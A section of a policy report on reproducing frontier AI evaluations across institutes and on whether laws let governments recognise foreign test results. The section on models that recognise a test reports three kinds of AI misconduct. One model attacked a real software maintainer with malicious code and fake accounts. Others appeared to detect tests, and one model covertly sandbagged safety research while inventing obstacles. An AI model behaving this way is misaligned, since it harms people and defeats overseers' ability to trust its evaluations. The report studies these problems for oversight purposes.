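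I think the two setups answer different questions. Testing models with identical software shows which one copes better under the same conditions. A government worried about hackers needs to know what a model can do with the best software available, because a capable hacker would use it.

### What the members agreed to record

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published after the San Diego meeting, lists points on which the members agreed. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of their results, and state how uncertain they are. NIST calls this consensus "preliminary". The members left open what an evaluator with little money should prioritise, how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model, and how much information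 to share. The last question matters most for reproducibility, because the pilot teams found their errors only by exchanging code and logs.

The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. Under the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, an evaluator should record:

- the purpose of the test and the exact ability it measures;
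- the version of the model, the company hosting it, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the prompts and settings, including those the evaluator tried and dropped, with the reasons;
- the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them into a score;
- the scoring rules and the version of the test software;
- complete logs of what the tested model and any automated grader did;
- the statistical uncertainty, and any comment by the model that it was being tested.

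The hosting company is on the list because hosts can run the same model in different forms, such as a compressed version that is cheaper to run but less capable. The document also recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a sample of responses.

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt to elicit a higher score on 100 questions may end up with a prompt that suits only those questions. The Network therefore also recommends adjusting the prompt on some questions and calculating the final score on others. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final score.

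Another institute with all these records could come close to repeating a test. But the guidance is voluntary, and it recommends keeping the logs without recommending that they be given to other governments. It covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It excludes agent tests, attempts to defeat safeguards, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, although these address much of the concern about frontier AI. It refers readers elsewhere for agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the Network's next guidance. The same page summarises a Canadian paper on sharing, which argues for as much openness as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon, launch a cyberattack or defeat a model's safeguards.

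### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Two institutes can run the same hacking test, get the same result and both be wrong, because the model may recognise the test and hold back. For example, a model that completes 30% of the tasks for each institute might complete 60% for a real criminal, and repeating the test would only make both institutes more confident in the wrong figure.

Models sometimes recognise tests. In the July 2025 exercise, one agent created a fake identity as instructed, then described the task as a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent appeared to recognise that its surroundings weren't real. More realistic tools would probably reduce such cases. But the Network warns in its guidance that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet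 have a good way to measure this unstated recognition.

A recent incident shows how hard test results can be to interpret. In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute's report, says that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise tests.

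A model can also do worse work without disclosing it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, compared with about 16% in matching tasks described as research on making AI more capable. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

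The finding shows that the stated purpose of a task can change a score by a third or more, even when the work is the same. Two institutes could record every setting on the Network's list and still get different results because only one described its test as safety research. If both did, they might agree on a score that was too low. The finding comes from research tasks, not tests of dangerous abilities, so it doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra holds back in government evaluations.

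### How closely two institutes can now agree

The best recent evidence on reproducibility comes from a joint evaluation that Singapore's and South Korea's institutes ran outside the Network's three exercises. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve everyday office tasks in which an agent could leak private information. In one, the agent had to send another company a meeting summary without revealing that its own side was considering legal action against that company. Each institute wrote six of the tasks and tested the same three models on all twelve, ten times each, with the same scoring rules but separately built software.

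The table shows how often each model completed a task correctly and without any leak.

| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two institutes' results were within five percentage points, and both institutes ranked the models in the same order on each set of tasks. The exception was Model B on Singapore's tasks, with a gap of 23 points. The gap was almost entirely in how often the model did the job properly. It leaked nothing in 100% of runs in Singapore and 98.3% in South Korea. For all three models, the institutes' figures for leak-free runs were within eight points of each other.

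These results are encouraging, but the institutes' findings may agree partly because both used the same AI model as the grader, so any consistent mistakes it made would have affected both sets of results. The leak figures also leave out risky steps that agents never reached, which were more common with South Korea's software. Each set had only six tasks, so one or two that worked differently in the two setups could explain most of the gap for Model B.

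AI evaluations are reproducible only under fairly narrow conditions. Institutes that exchange code, settings and logs can get similar scores on questions with definite answers. When they build their software separately, they may still agree on which model did better, but a percentage score means little without a description of the test setup. None of the joint exercises has tested whether institutes can reproduce findings about how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

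## Which laws and institutions could recognise foreign AI evaluations

Japan recognises a firewall certificate from Spain because both governments joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Frontier AI has no equivalent agreement, so even when two institutes get the same score, a foreign result has legal effect only where a domestic law allows for it. EU law is the most open to foreign results because it requires developers to produce evidence about their models without specifying which country the evidence must come from.

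### The EU's duties on developers

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could affect the whole European market. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The article does not require a certificate, or the European Commission's approval before release.

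A developer can show that it meets these duties by following an approved code of practice, until a European standard replaces the code. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could cite a British or American evaluation as part of its evidence, but the Commission would decide whether that was adequate.

The code's safety and security chapter gives foreign evaluators a more definite role. Companies that sign it must normally have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models, good information security and financial independence from the developer. The code does not require a particular nationality, licence or accreditation, so Britain's AI Security Institute or a Californian non-profit could do the work.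 The developer would report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

This is the clearest route for a foreign evaluation today, but the developer chooses the evaluator, and the AI Office does not have to agree with the findings. The developer can also skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days.

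Some government tests might not meet the code's standards. Under the code, evaluators should try at least as hard as potential misusers to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and the code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. The British institute's early automated tests took one to two weeks, so a report based on them alone would probably fall short.

### The Commission's own tests

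Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to test these models itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office do so if it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model, including source code, and a developer that refuses faces a fine.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't record what the testers did. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

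The articles on evaluations don't require the Commission to accept a foreign result, or even to consider one. But a developer still has a reason to offer one, because a thorough British report may give the AI Office the information it needs, and the Office would then have weaker grounds for testing compliance itself. The Office could still investigate a systemic risk.

A foreign test result may matter more in the EU if it is alarming. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model if a majority of them agree, and they could base that alert on a test from Singapore. A foreign warning could therefore lead to an EU investigation without any recognition agreement, much as a CERT can act on a warning from abroad. A reassuring result would only help the developer argue its case.

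The Commission can also appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to test a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the panel's seats for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so a full panel could include at most 12 people from elsewhere. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a British researcher could join, but not as a delegate of the British institute. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against the most experienced foreign evaluators, who often got access to models through such contracts.

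### Why the EU's recognition clause misses frontier models

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies assess certain products before they go on sale. The AI Act allows a body in another country to do the same work if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements (European Commission, *Article 39*). According to a recital, the Commission should actively pursue such agreements (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*).

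However, the clause is in the chapter on "high-risk AI systems", which covers particular uses of AI such as some facial recognition. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 39* notes that the Act also defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk system meets that chapter's requirements. The duties on the most capable general-purpose models are in a different chapter, which gives notified bodies no role in checking compliance. The clause therefore almost certainly doesn't cover these models. If a company built a high-risk product on a frontier model, a foreign body could in principle assess the product, but its certificate would not cover the model.

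### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American government has no comparable power to demand a model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued on 2 June, directed several agencies to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days and to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

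The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. In a social media post that King & Spalding quote, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

The order doesn't mention foreign evaluations. An American agency can read a British report and act on it, but no rule sets how much weight the agency should give it. Foreign governments would also find American results hard to use. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, but it doesn't mention allies. A foreign institute that learned only that the NSA had designated a model would not know which tasks the model had completed or what the threshold was.

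The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's institute, is part of NIST. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The order names NIST's director as someone to consult but does not mention CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks testing under the order may build on CAISI's work, which covers biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking.

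### State laws

Binding duties on American developers come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must cover the developer's approach to international standards and its use of outside assessors (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer could therefore describe a British evaluation in its framework, but this would not excuse it from any other duty.

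California accepts compliance with other rules in one case. The state's emergency services office can designate federal rules on reporting serious incidents as "substantially equivalent" to its own, as Morrison Foerster (2025) explain. A developer then meets the state's reporting duty by declaring that it will follow the federal rules and doing so. This clause covers only federal rules, but a legislature could write a similar one for foreign evaluations.

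An earlier version of California's bill required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns. New York's law follows the same template as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a foreign evaluation probably has a similar role under both.

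Illinois went further in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay for an independent compliance audit every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that neither California nor New York has an equivalent, and that Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

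The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own published framework, so a foreign model test could support the audit but not replace it. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A report from the British institute could help the auditor confirm that the test took place, but the auditor would still have to check whether the developer kept its other promises.

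One evaluator could also work under several laws. The EU's code and the Illinois law both require evaluators to be independent of the developer, so a developer might hire the same firm for both and let it reuse much of its evidence. That would save some repeated work without any government formally recognising another's results.

### Britain and Asia

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and its findings have no automatic legal effect. The institute can use foreign evaluations as it sees fit, but a developer gains no legal benefit from submitting them.

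Asian governments differ in what they require of AI companies. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties for developers, so there is little for a foreign evaluation to satisfy. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. South Korea and Singapore have jointly tested AI agents, but the test did not commit either government to accept the other's findings.

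The table compares the main European and American routes.

| Authority | Evidence it can demand | Legal effect | Route for foreign results |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The developer's evaluations; access to the model, including its weights | Fines; can keep a model off the market | Through the developer's report, an alert from the panel or a foreign expert; no duty to accept |
| US federal agencies | None under the June order; developers volunteer access | Designation as a "covered frontier model"; no licence | None stated |
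| California | Published safety framework; incident reports | Enforcement by the attorney general | Developer can cite them; the equivalence clause covers only federal incident rules |
| New York | Much the same as California | Enforcement by the attorney general | Probably the same as citing them in California |
| Illinois | Framework and incident reports; annual audit from 2028 | Penalties of up to $3 million per violation | Auditor could use them as evidence |
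| UK AI Security Institute | None; access by agreement | None | Free to use them |

### Proposals for making results portable

The most detailed proposal, by Brundage and colleagues, concerns private auditors. It suggests four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. Like the Common Criteria's EALs, they measure the depth of the examination, so a high level would not mean that a model was safe. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

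The paper recommends AAL-1, which it equates with the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. It recommends that the leading developers soon aim for AAL-2, which gives auditors more access to confidential information and a broader look at how the company manages risk. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A shared scale would help a foreign government see how far a reassuring report depends on the developer's own statements. But the government would also need to know that AAL-2 audits were equally thorough in different countries.

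Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditors honest through an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. They model this body on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Governments would approve its standards, but a non-profit would run it so that it could keep up with the industry. If several countries trusted such a body, each would have less need to check foreign auditors itself.

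*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford, suggests that Britain's institute and the EU AI Office recognise each other's evaluation results, beginning with a memorandum of understanding. They could also share work. Britain could concentrate on new methods, for example, while the AI Office standardised tests and used them in regulation. The brief points out that British tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks could help developers show that they comply with EU law.

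However, the brief only lists mutual recognition in a table of ideas, without conditions for when one side should accept the other's results. The same table limits joint testing to models already on the market. Thurnherr and colleagues would keep work separate where it involves sensitive information, such as pre-release tests for national security threats. Those are among the tests a second government would most want to see. The brief was also written before the AI Office had tested any models or gained its power to demand access.

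The five-step roadmap on the OECD's site, which gives its authors' views rather than the OECD's, is the least specific of these proposals. It calls for evaluations that balance common standards with local languages and customs, continue throughout a system's life, and suit the system's place in the supply chain. It also calls for qualified examiners and a test-development process that draws on many countries. According to the roadmap, standardised tests would cut companies' costs even if some countries required them and others kept them voluntary. That is plausible, because a company could run the same test in both places, but the roadmap doesn't explain when one government should accept another's result.

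### Secrecy, licensing and national control

Confidentiality makes recognising foreign evaluations harder. The EU has to protect developers' trade secrets, and a hacking test can lose its value if the questions leak. A foreign government may therefore see only a conclusion, as with a Common Criteria certificate. That is a problem for AI because competent institutes in the joint tests got different scores until they compared code and logs. Governments could share those records confidentially with a few allies, but officials elsewhere would still have to accept the conclusion without checking it.

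Governments also have to decide whether evaluators should need a licence. Licensing could keep careless evaluators from working and stop developers from picking lenient ones, as vendors can with Common Criteria laboratories. But few organisations can do this work well, and a strict licence might shut out small groups with the best methods. The British government has judged it too early to accredit firms that assess AI. Illinois has little time to build up a supply of auditors, roughly a year and a half from its law's adoption according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

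Licensing evaluators probably matters more across borders than at home. The AI Office can question an evaluator that a developer has used and, if it isn't satisfied, run its own tests on the model. A country without that power would have to rely much more on whoever had vouched for the evaluator. The EU's code sets qualifications for evaluators without requiring a licence, but it initially leaves the developer to decide whether an evaluator meets them.

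Even a licensed evaluator might not persuade a government to give up its own judgement on national security. The June order leaves the decision on covered models to the director of the NSA, and the CCRA lets members refuse certificates for systems that handle classified information. Governments also protect different systems. A hacking test that satisfies the NSA may not cover the software used in Polish hospitals. Poland could still use the American result to decide what to test first, if the NSA was willing to share it.

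## Which design features would carry over to AI evaluations

None of the European, American or British rules obliges a regulator to accept a foreign evaluation of a frontier AI model. Governments that wanted to change this could borrow rules from the cybersecurity agreements, but a rule that works for firewalls may depend on a condition that AI models don't meet. For each rule, governments would need to know what the evidence shows, what condition made the rule work, whether frontier AI meets it, and what to change if it doesn't.

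### Managed mutual recognition

The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis argues that governments never simply accept each other's rules. Nicolaïdis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe recognition as a transfer of authority in which the country a product comes from takes over part of the job of protecting buyers in the country where it is sold. They call recognition "managed" because the importing country agrees only on certain conditions, and the two governments have to settle which differences between their systems they can tolerate.

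Nicolaïdis's *Managed Mutual Recognition* lists four ways in which such agreements vary: how similar the two systems must be beforehand, how automatic acceptance is, how much access it gives, and what safeguards remain afterwards. Her main example is the European system for professional qualifications, which took effect in 1991. A country could not reject a qualified foreigner outright for inadequate training, but it could require a test or a period of supervised work if the training differed substantially. In the first two years, automatic acceptance between Britain and Ireland ranged from 96% for solicitors to about a third for secondary school teachers. An AI agreement could be just as uneven. Governments might accept a foreign score on a set of maths problems automatically, but want to check a finding about biological weapons.

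A government that loses confidence in its partner can also withdraw recognition. This threat keeps the partner careful only if the government can notice falling standards and resume doing evaluations itself. A government that had relied on British evaluations for five years might have nobody left who could test a model. Withdrawal would also achieve less for an AI model than for a firewall, because a ministry can stop buying a firewall, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

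Nicolaidis and Shaffer also point out that much recognition happens without an agreement. The United States, for example, imported Mexican goods made under weaker labour laws without first negotiating over those laws. Similarly, people in many countries use American and Chinese models that their own governments have never tested. If those governments didn't rely on foreign evaluations, they would often have none.

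The theory of mutual recognition comes from trade, where exporters want to avoid repeating tests in every country. AI developers have less to gain from it, because few governments require their models to be tested. Demand for recognition will probably stay weak until more governments require testing.

### Why nobody can list a model's behaviour

A Protection Profile works because a laboratory can check its requirements one at a time. If a vendor claims twelve sets of encryption methods, the evaluator tries each one on the device and observes the result. Patel argues that this approach fails for a component that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody listed that behaviour and it can change whenever the developer changes the weights. Testers have to discover the component's typical failures, such as errors on inputs that an attacker has designed to confuse it, because they cannot specify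 them beforehand. Patel finds it unclear what a requirement for such a component should contain.

Testers cannot try every possible input to a firewall or an AI model. An engineer who sees a firewall reject one expired credential has good reason to expect it to reject the next, because the same few lines of code handle both. A single refusal from a model is weaker evidence, because a model that refuses to write malware in English might still write it in Telugu, or for a user who calls it a school exercise.

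A model's failure to complete a cyberattack is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, its safeguards may have stopped it, or it may have recognised the test.

Evaluators can solve part of this problem by choosing tasks at random from a defined category and estimating how often the model succeeds. Sampling works well for averages but badly for rare failures. If a safeguard fails on one request in 1,000, an evaluator who sends 100 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who automates 5,000 requests has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Governments can therefore have more confidence in a foreign finding that a model can do something than in a finding that it never will.

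### How the features compare

The table shows what each cybersecurity feature depends on and whether frontier AI meets that condition.

| Feature | What it depends on | Does frontier AI meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer assessment and observed trials | Access to real evaluation records | Yes, between willing institutes | Transfers |
| Published scope and limits | Details that are safe to publish | Mostly | Transfers |
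| Fast incident channel | Someone who can fix the problem | Yes, except for open-weight models | Transfers |
| Shared method | Requirements that laboratories can test one by one | Only for some tasks | Needs changes |
| Ceiling on recognition | Deeper tests that include the shallower ones | No | Needs changes |
| National security exception | Sensitive uses that are separate from ordinary ones | Rarely | Needs changes |
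| Government review of laboratories | Reviewers who are separate from the testers | Often not | Needs changes |
| Payment separate from choice of evaluator | A body that can assign evaluators | Not yet | Needs changes |
| Expiry and retesting | Versions that change slowly | No | Needs changes |
| Narrow, checkable commitments | Acts that outsiders can see | Rarely | Needs changes |
| Consequences in procurement or law | A buyer or regulator with power over the developer | In some places | Needs changes |
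| Complete list of required behaviour | Behaviour that designers specified | No | Does not transfer |
| Certificate valid for five years | A fixed product | No | Does not transfer |
| Reuse of a component's certificate | A component that works the same way in every product | No | Does not transfer |

### Features that transfer

Peer assessment would carry over to AI evaluations with little change. Under the procedure in Common Criteria (2004), foreign experts visit a new certifying body and review at least one complete or nearly complete evaluation. Nobody has measured whether these visits make products more secure, but the visits can show whether evaluators follow their own manual. In the first joint AI test, the three institutes similarly found their errors by reading each other's code and logs.

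Government AI institutes could start peer assessment now. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share good practice in evaluation and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Staff exchanges would become peer assessment if the visitors also recorded their findings and other governments could read them.

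Under the Common Criteria procedure, the body under review prepares the list of candidate evaluations. The list needs only two entries, so the body can leave out its worst work. AI institutes should instead let visitors choose from all their recent evaluations and rerun some of the tasks. Visits should also take place more often than every five years, because evaluation methods change much faster than that.

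The practice of publishing an evaluation's scope and limits would also carry over to AI. The IBM 4758's certificate was accurate, but most customers didn't realise that it covered only the hardware. Patel explains that a laboratory learns in detail what it tested thoroughly and what it barely tested, but the certificate reduces this to certified or not. Frontier AI has no such certificate yet, so governments can avoid creating one. An evaluation report could open with a few standard lines giving the model version, the dangers tested, the effort spent, whether safeguards were on, and what was left untested.

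One of those opening lines should cover the developer's internal use of its AI system. A firewall can't protect or endanger a customer until someone installs it, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI system can cause harm even if the developer never releases it. They would publish redacted reports and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Some details have to stay secret because a developer could train its next model on published test questions. Patel doubts that procurement officials would read more detail if they had it, which is a good reason to keep the opening lines short.

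The third feature that transfers is a fast incident channel. In the CERT trials, warnings worked best when they reached someone who could fix the problem. Hosted AI models meet this condition better than most internet servers because a developer can change a model for all its users at once, which nobody can do for open-weight models.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that Britain and the EU should agree on what counts as an AI incident, make their reports compatible, and handle very sensitive cases, such as break-ins at AI companies, separately. The notice that failed to alert Estonia to the ROCA vulnerability shows how specific a warning needs to be. A warning should say which version is affected and how to reproduce the problem, and it should go to the developer and all partner institutes at the same time. Recipients can then check the problem themselves, so sharing warnings requires much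 less trust between governments than recognition does.

### Features that need changes

An AI version of a collaborative Protection Profile could specify a shared method for measuring a model instead of listing everything the model must do. It would set out how to choose the tasks, run the model and score the answers.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always score models in the same way but may have to adapt their prompts to bring out what each model can do. Patel describes a similar conflict in the Common Criteria. The American system makes products comparable but gives up graded depth, while Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) keep graded depth but make products harder to compare. AI institutes could run each evaluation twice, once with a standard setup that others can repeat and once with the best tools available. They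 would also have to update the method several times a year, much faster than the groups that write collaborative Protection Profiles have worked.

Under the CCRA's **ceiling on recognition**, members can recognise a deeper evaluation up to their limit because an EAL 4 evaluation includes everything in an EAL 2 evaluation. AI tests aren't nested in this way. For example, a study of how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory doesn't include a multiple-choice test.

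A ceiling for AI evaluations should therefore depend on the type of claim. Governments could start with automated tests that have definite answers, and add agent tests once institutes can reliably reproduce the results. At first this would exclude much of what worries governments most, but a wider agreement would commit them to accepting results that a second institute might not get.

An agreement between France and Germany may be a better model than EALs. Under ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, the two countries recognise each other's "fixed-time" certificates, which come from evaluations with a set time limit. They also undertake to keep the level of assurance comparable and to improve their methods together. An AI institute could likewise report what it found with, say, 20 days of expert work and a stated amount of computing. A government that recognised this result would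 accept it as an account of what the evaluators found within those limits, without assuming that they would find nothing else with more time or computing.

The CCRA's national security exception lets a member reject a firewall's certificate for classified networks and accept it for ordinary offices. National security is harder to separate from other purposes in frontier AI, because the tests that matter most to the public, such as those for hacking and biological weapons, are also those that security agencies want to keep secret. American testing agreements from May 2026 let developers supply models with reduced or no safeguards for national security tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Foreign governments may see few of the results from these tests.

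A government can also obstruct its partners' testing, as the White House did when it briefly asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute. An AI agreement would need an exception that lets governments withhold results, since they would be unlikely to sign without one. But it could require them to disclose that they are withholding a result, and to warn partners about serious dangers even then. Partners would have trouble checking whether a government had given those warnings.

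Little evidence shows that government review keeps laboratories strict, beyond the case of the PIN-entry device that a laboratory passed without such review. Government institutes do much of the frontier AI testing themselves, so a separate body would have to review their work.

Existing accreditation organisations could check how an institute keeps its records, protects secrets and avoids conflicts of interest, even before experts agree on how to judge a model. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* similarly proposes certifying a company's management system as well as its product.

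**Payment and the choice of evaluator.** Under the Common Criteria, vendors choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These auditors will have the same reason to be lenient.

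Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with a public body assigning the auditors. This would be easier to run for AI than for firewalls because there are only a few leading AI developers. But if only three firms are qualified to audit, each may still hope to win other work from the companies it audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Under the Orange Book, government evaluators did the testing, so vendors could not choose a laboratory, but the evaluators were slow. No study in the cybersecurity evidence compares assigned laboratories with chosen ones, so the case for separating auditors from the developers they audit rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

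**Expiry and retesting.** A five-year certificate suits a product that changes little. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding expire automatically when a key assumption behind it stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts of the system.

Results can also go out of date when the model stays the same, because people build better tools around it. An evaluation should therefore also expire after a set time, perhaps six months. Under the EU's rules for certified products, a vendor that fixes a serious flaw has to return to the laboratory to keep its certificate, which risks delaying the fix. An AI developer should be able to strengthen a safeguard immediately and have the model retested afterwards.

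Customers also need to know whether the model they are using is the one the institute tested. An AI service could report its model version and safeguards so that customers' software could compare them with the evaluation report. Patel suggests a similar status command for firewalls.

Narrow commitments would carry over to AI evaluations. Researchers could study the US–China accord and the Budapest Convention because outsiders could observe hacking or its traces. Broad AI statements are harder to check. For example, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reaffirms a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe and useful AI, but nobody could show that a government had broken that commitment. The American companies' promise to hire auditors by 31 December is much easier to check, although a company could keep it by hiring a weak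 auditor.

Much of what matters in frontier AI happens inside companies, so a useful commitment has to create evidence outsiders can see. For example, a developer could promise to name the evaluator, the model version and the dates of testing on the day it releases a model. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could make the United States and China each more confident that the other is keeping shared commitments, and so let them cooperate on more risks. The security firm FireEye could observe Chinese hackers without their consent, but most AI evaluators can see only what the developer shows them.

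**Consequences.** The evidence on the Budapest Convention suggests that the prospect of cross-border enforcement can reduce attacks. Internet users also fixed infected machines far more often when their provider restricted their connection. In AI, the EU and some American states can impose penalties, but many governments can't. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, though the call does not bind developers.

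Procurement requirements could come sooner. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defence. A ministry could accept an evaluation from any of several foreign institutes, much as it accepts a Common Criteria certificate. However, it couldn't influence a developer that didn't want its business. Developers also have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator when more depends on the result, so governments should stop them from choosing their own evaluators before the stakes become high.

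### Features that do not transfer

A complete list of required behaviour does not carry over, for the reasons Patel gives. Governments can still list particular things a model must not do and test for them, but passing every test would not show that the model's other behaviour was safe. A certificate that stays valid for five years does not carry over either, because a five-year-old model dates from 2021 and predates almost everything that governments now test for.

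Evaluators also can't reuse results for a component the way a laboratory testing a bank card reuses the chip's certificate. Training an existing model further for a new purpose can change its abilities or weaken its safeguards. The earlier evaluation can help the next evaluator decide what to test, but it can't replace new testing.

### Two countries and one threshold

An invented example shows how several of these features would work together. Country A gives a model 100 cyberattack tasks, and the model completes 42. Country B gives it another 100 tasks, chosen independently from the same large collection, and it completes 55. Both countries require extra safeguards for models that complete at least 50%, so the developer must add them in Country B but not in Country A.

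The two results may differ only by chance. If a model's true success rate is p, its score on n randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which measures how far scores typically stray from the true rate. Here it is about 5 percentage points for each country. For the gap between the two scores, it is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The 13-point gap is therefore a little under two standard errors. Even if both countries tested the model in exactly the same way, they would see a gap at least this large about one time in fifteen.

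Neither score is enough by itself to settle the legal question. Each has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so the true rate could be slightly above 50% given A's result, or well below 50% given B's. In the two results combined, the model completed 97 of 200 tasks, or 48.5%, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

Shared tasks would make the scores easier to compare, because neither country could happen to choose an easier set. If the model got different results in the two countries on only ten of 100 shared tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 3 points instead of 7. But sharing tasks wouldn't make either country's score more accurate. If the tasks were easier than real attacks, both countries would overestimate the danger by the same amount. The countries would do better to share some tasks, to check that their laboratories agree, and use separate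 ones to cover more kinds of attack.

Country B might also have gotten a different result because it gave the model more attempts or a larger token budget. The same model could score below 50% with one attempt per task and above it with ten, so to remove this cause of the gap, the law would have to specify the setup as well as the threshold. Governments would also need to update the setup as attackers' tools improved.

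The countries could also agree that a score between 40% and 60% leads to more testing rather than a legal decision. This range extends two standard errors on either side of the threshold, and both original scores fall inside it. With 400 new tasks, the standard error would drop to 2.5 points, so a score of 56% would be fairly clear evidence that the model exceeded the threshold. The line at 40% would still be sharp, but a model that crossed it would only be tested again.

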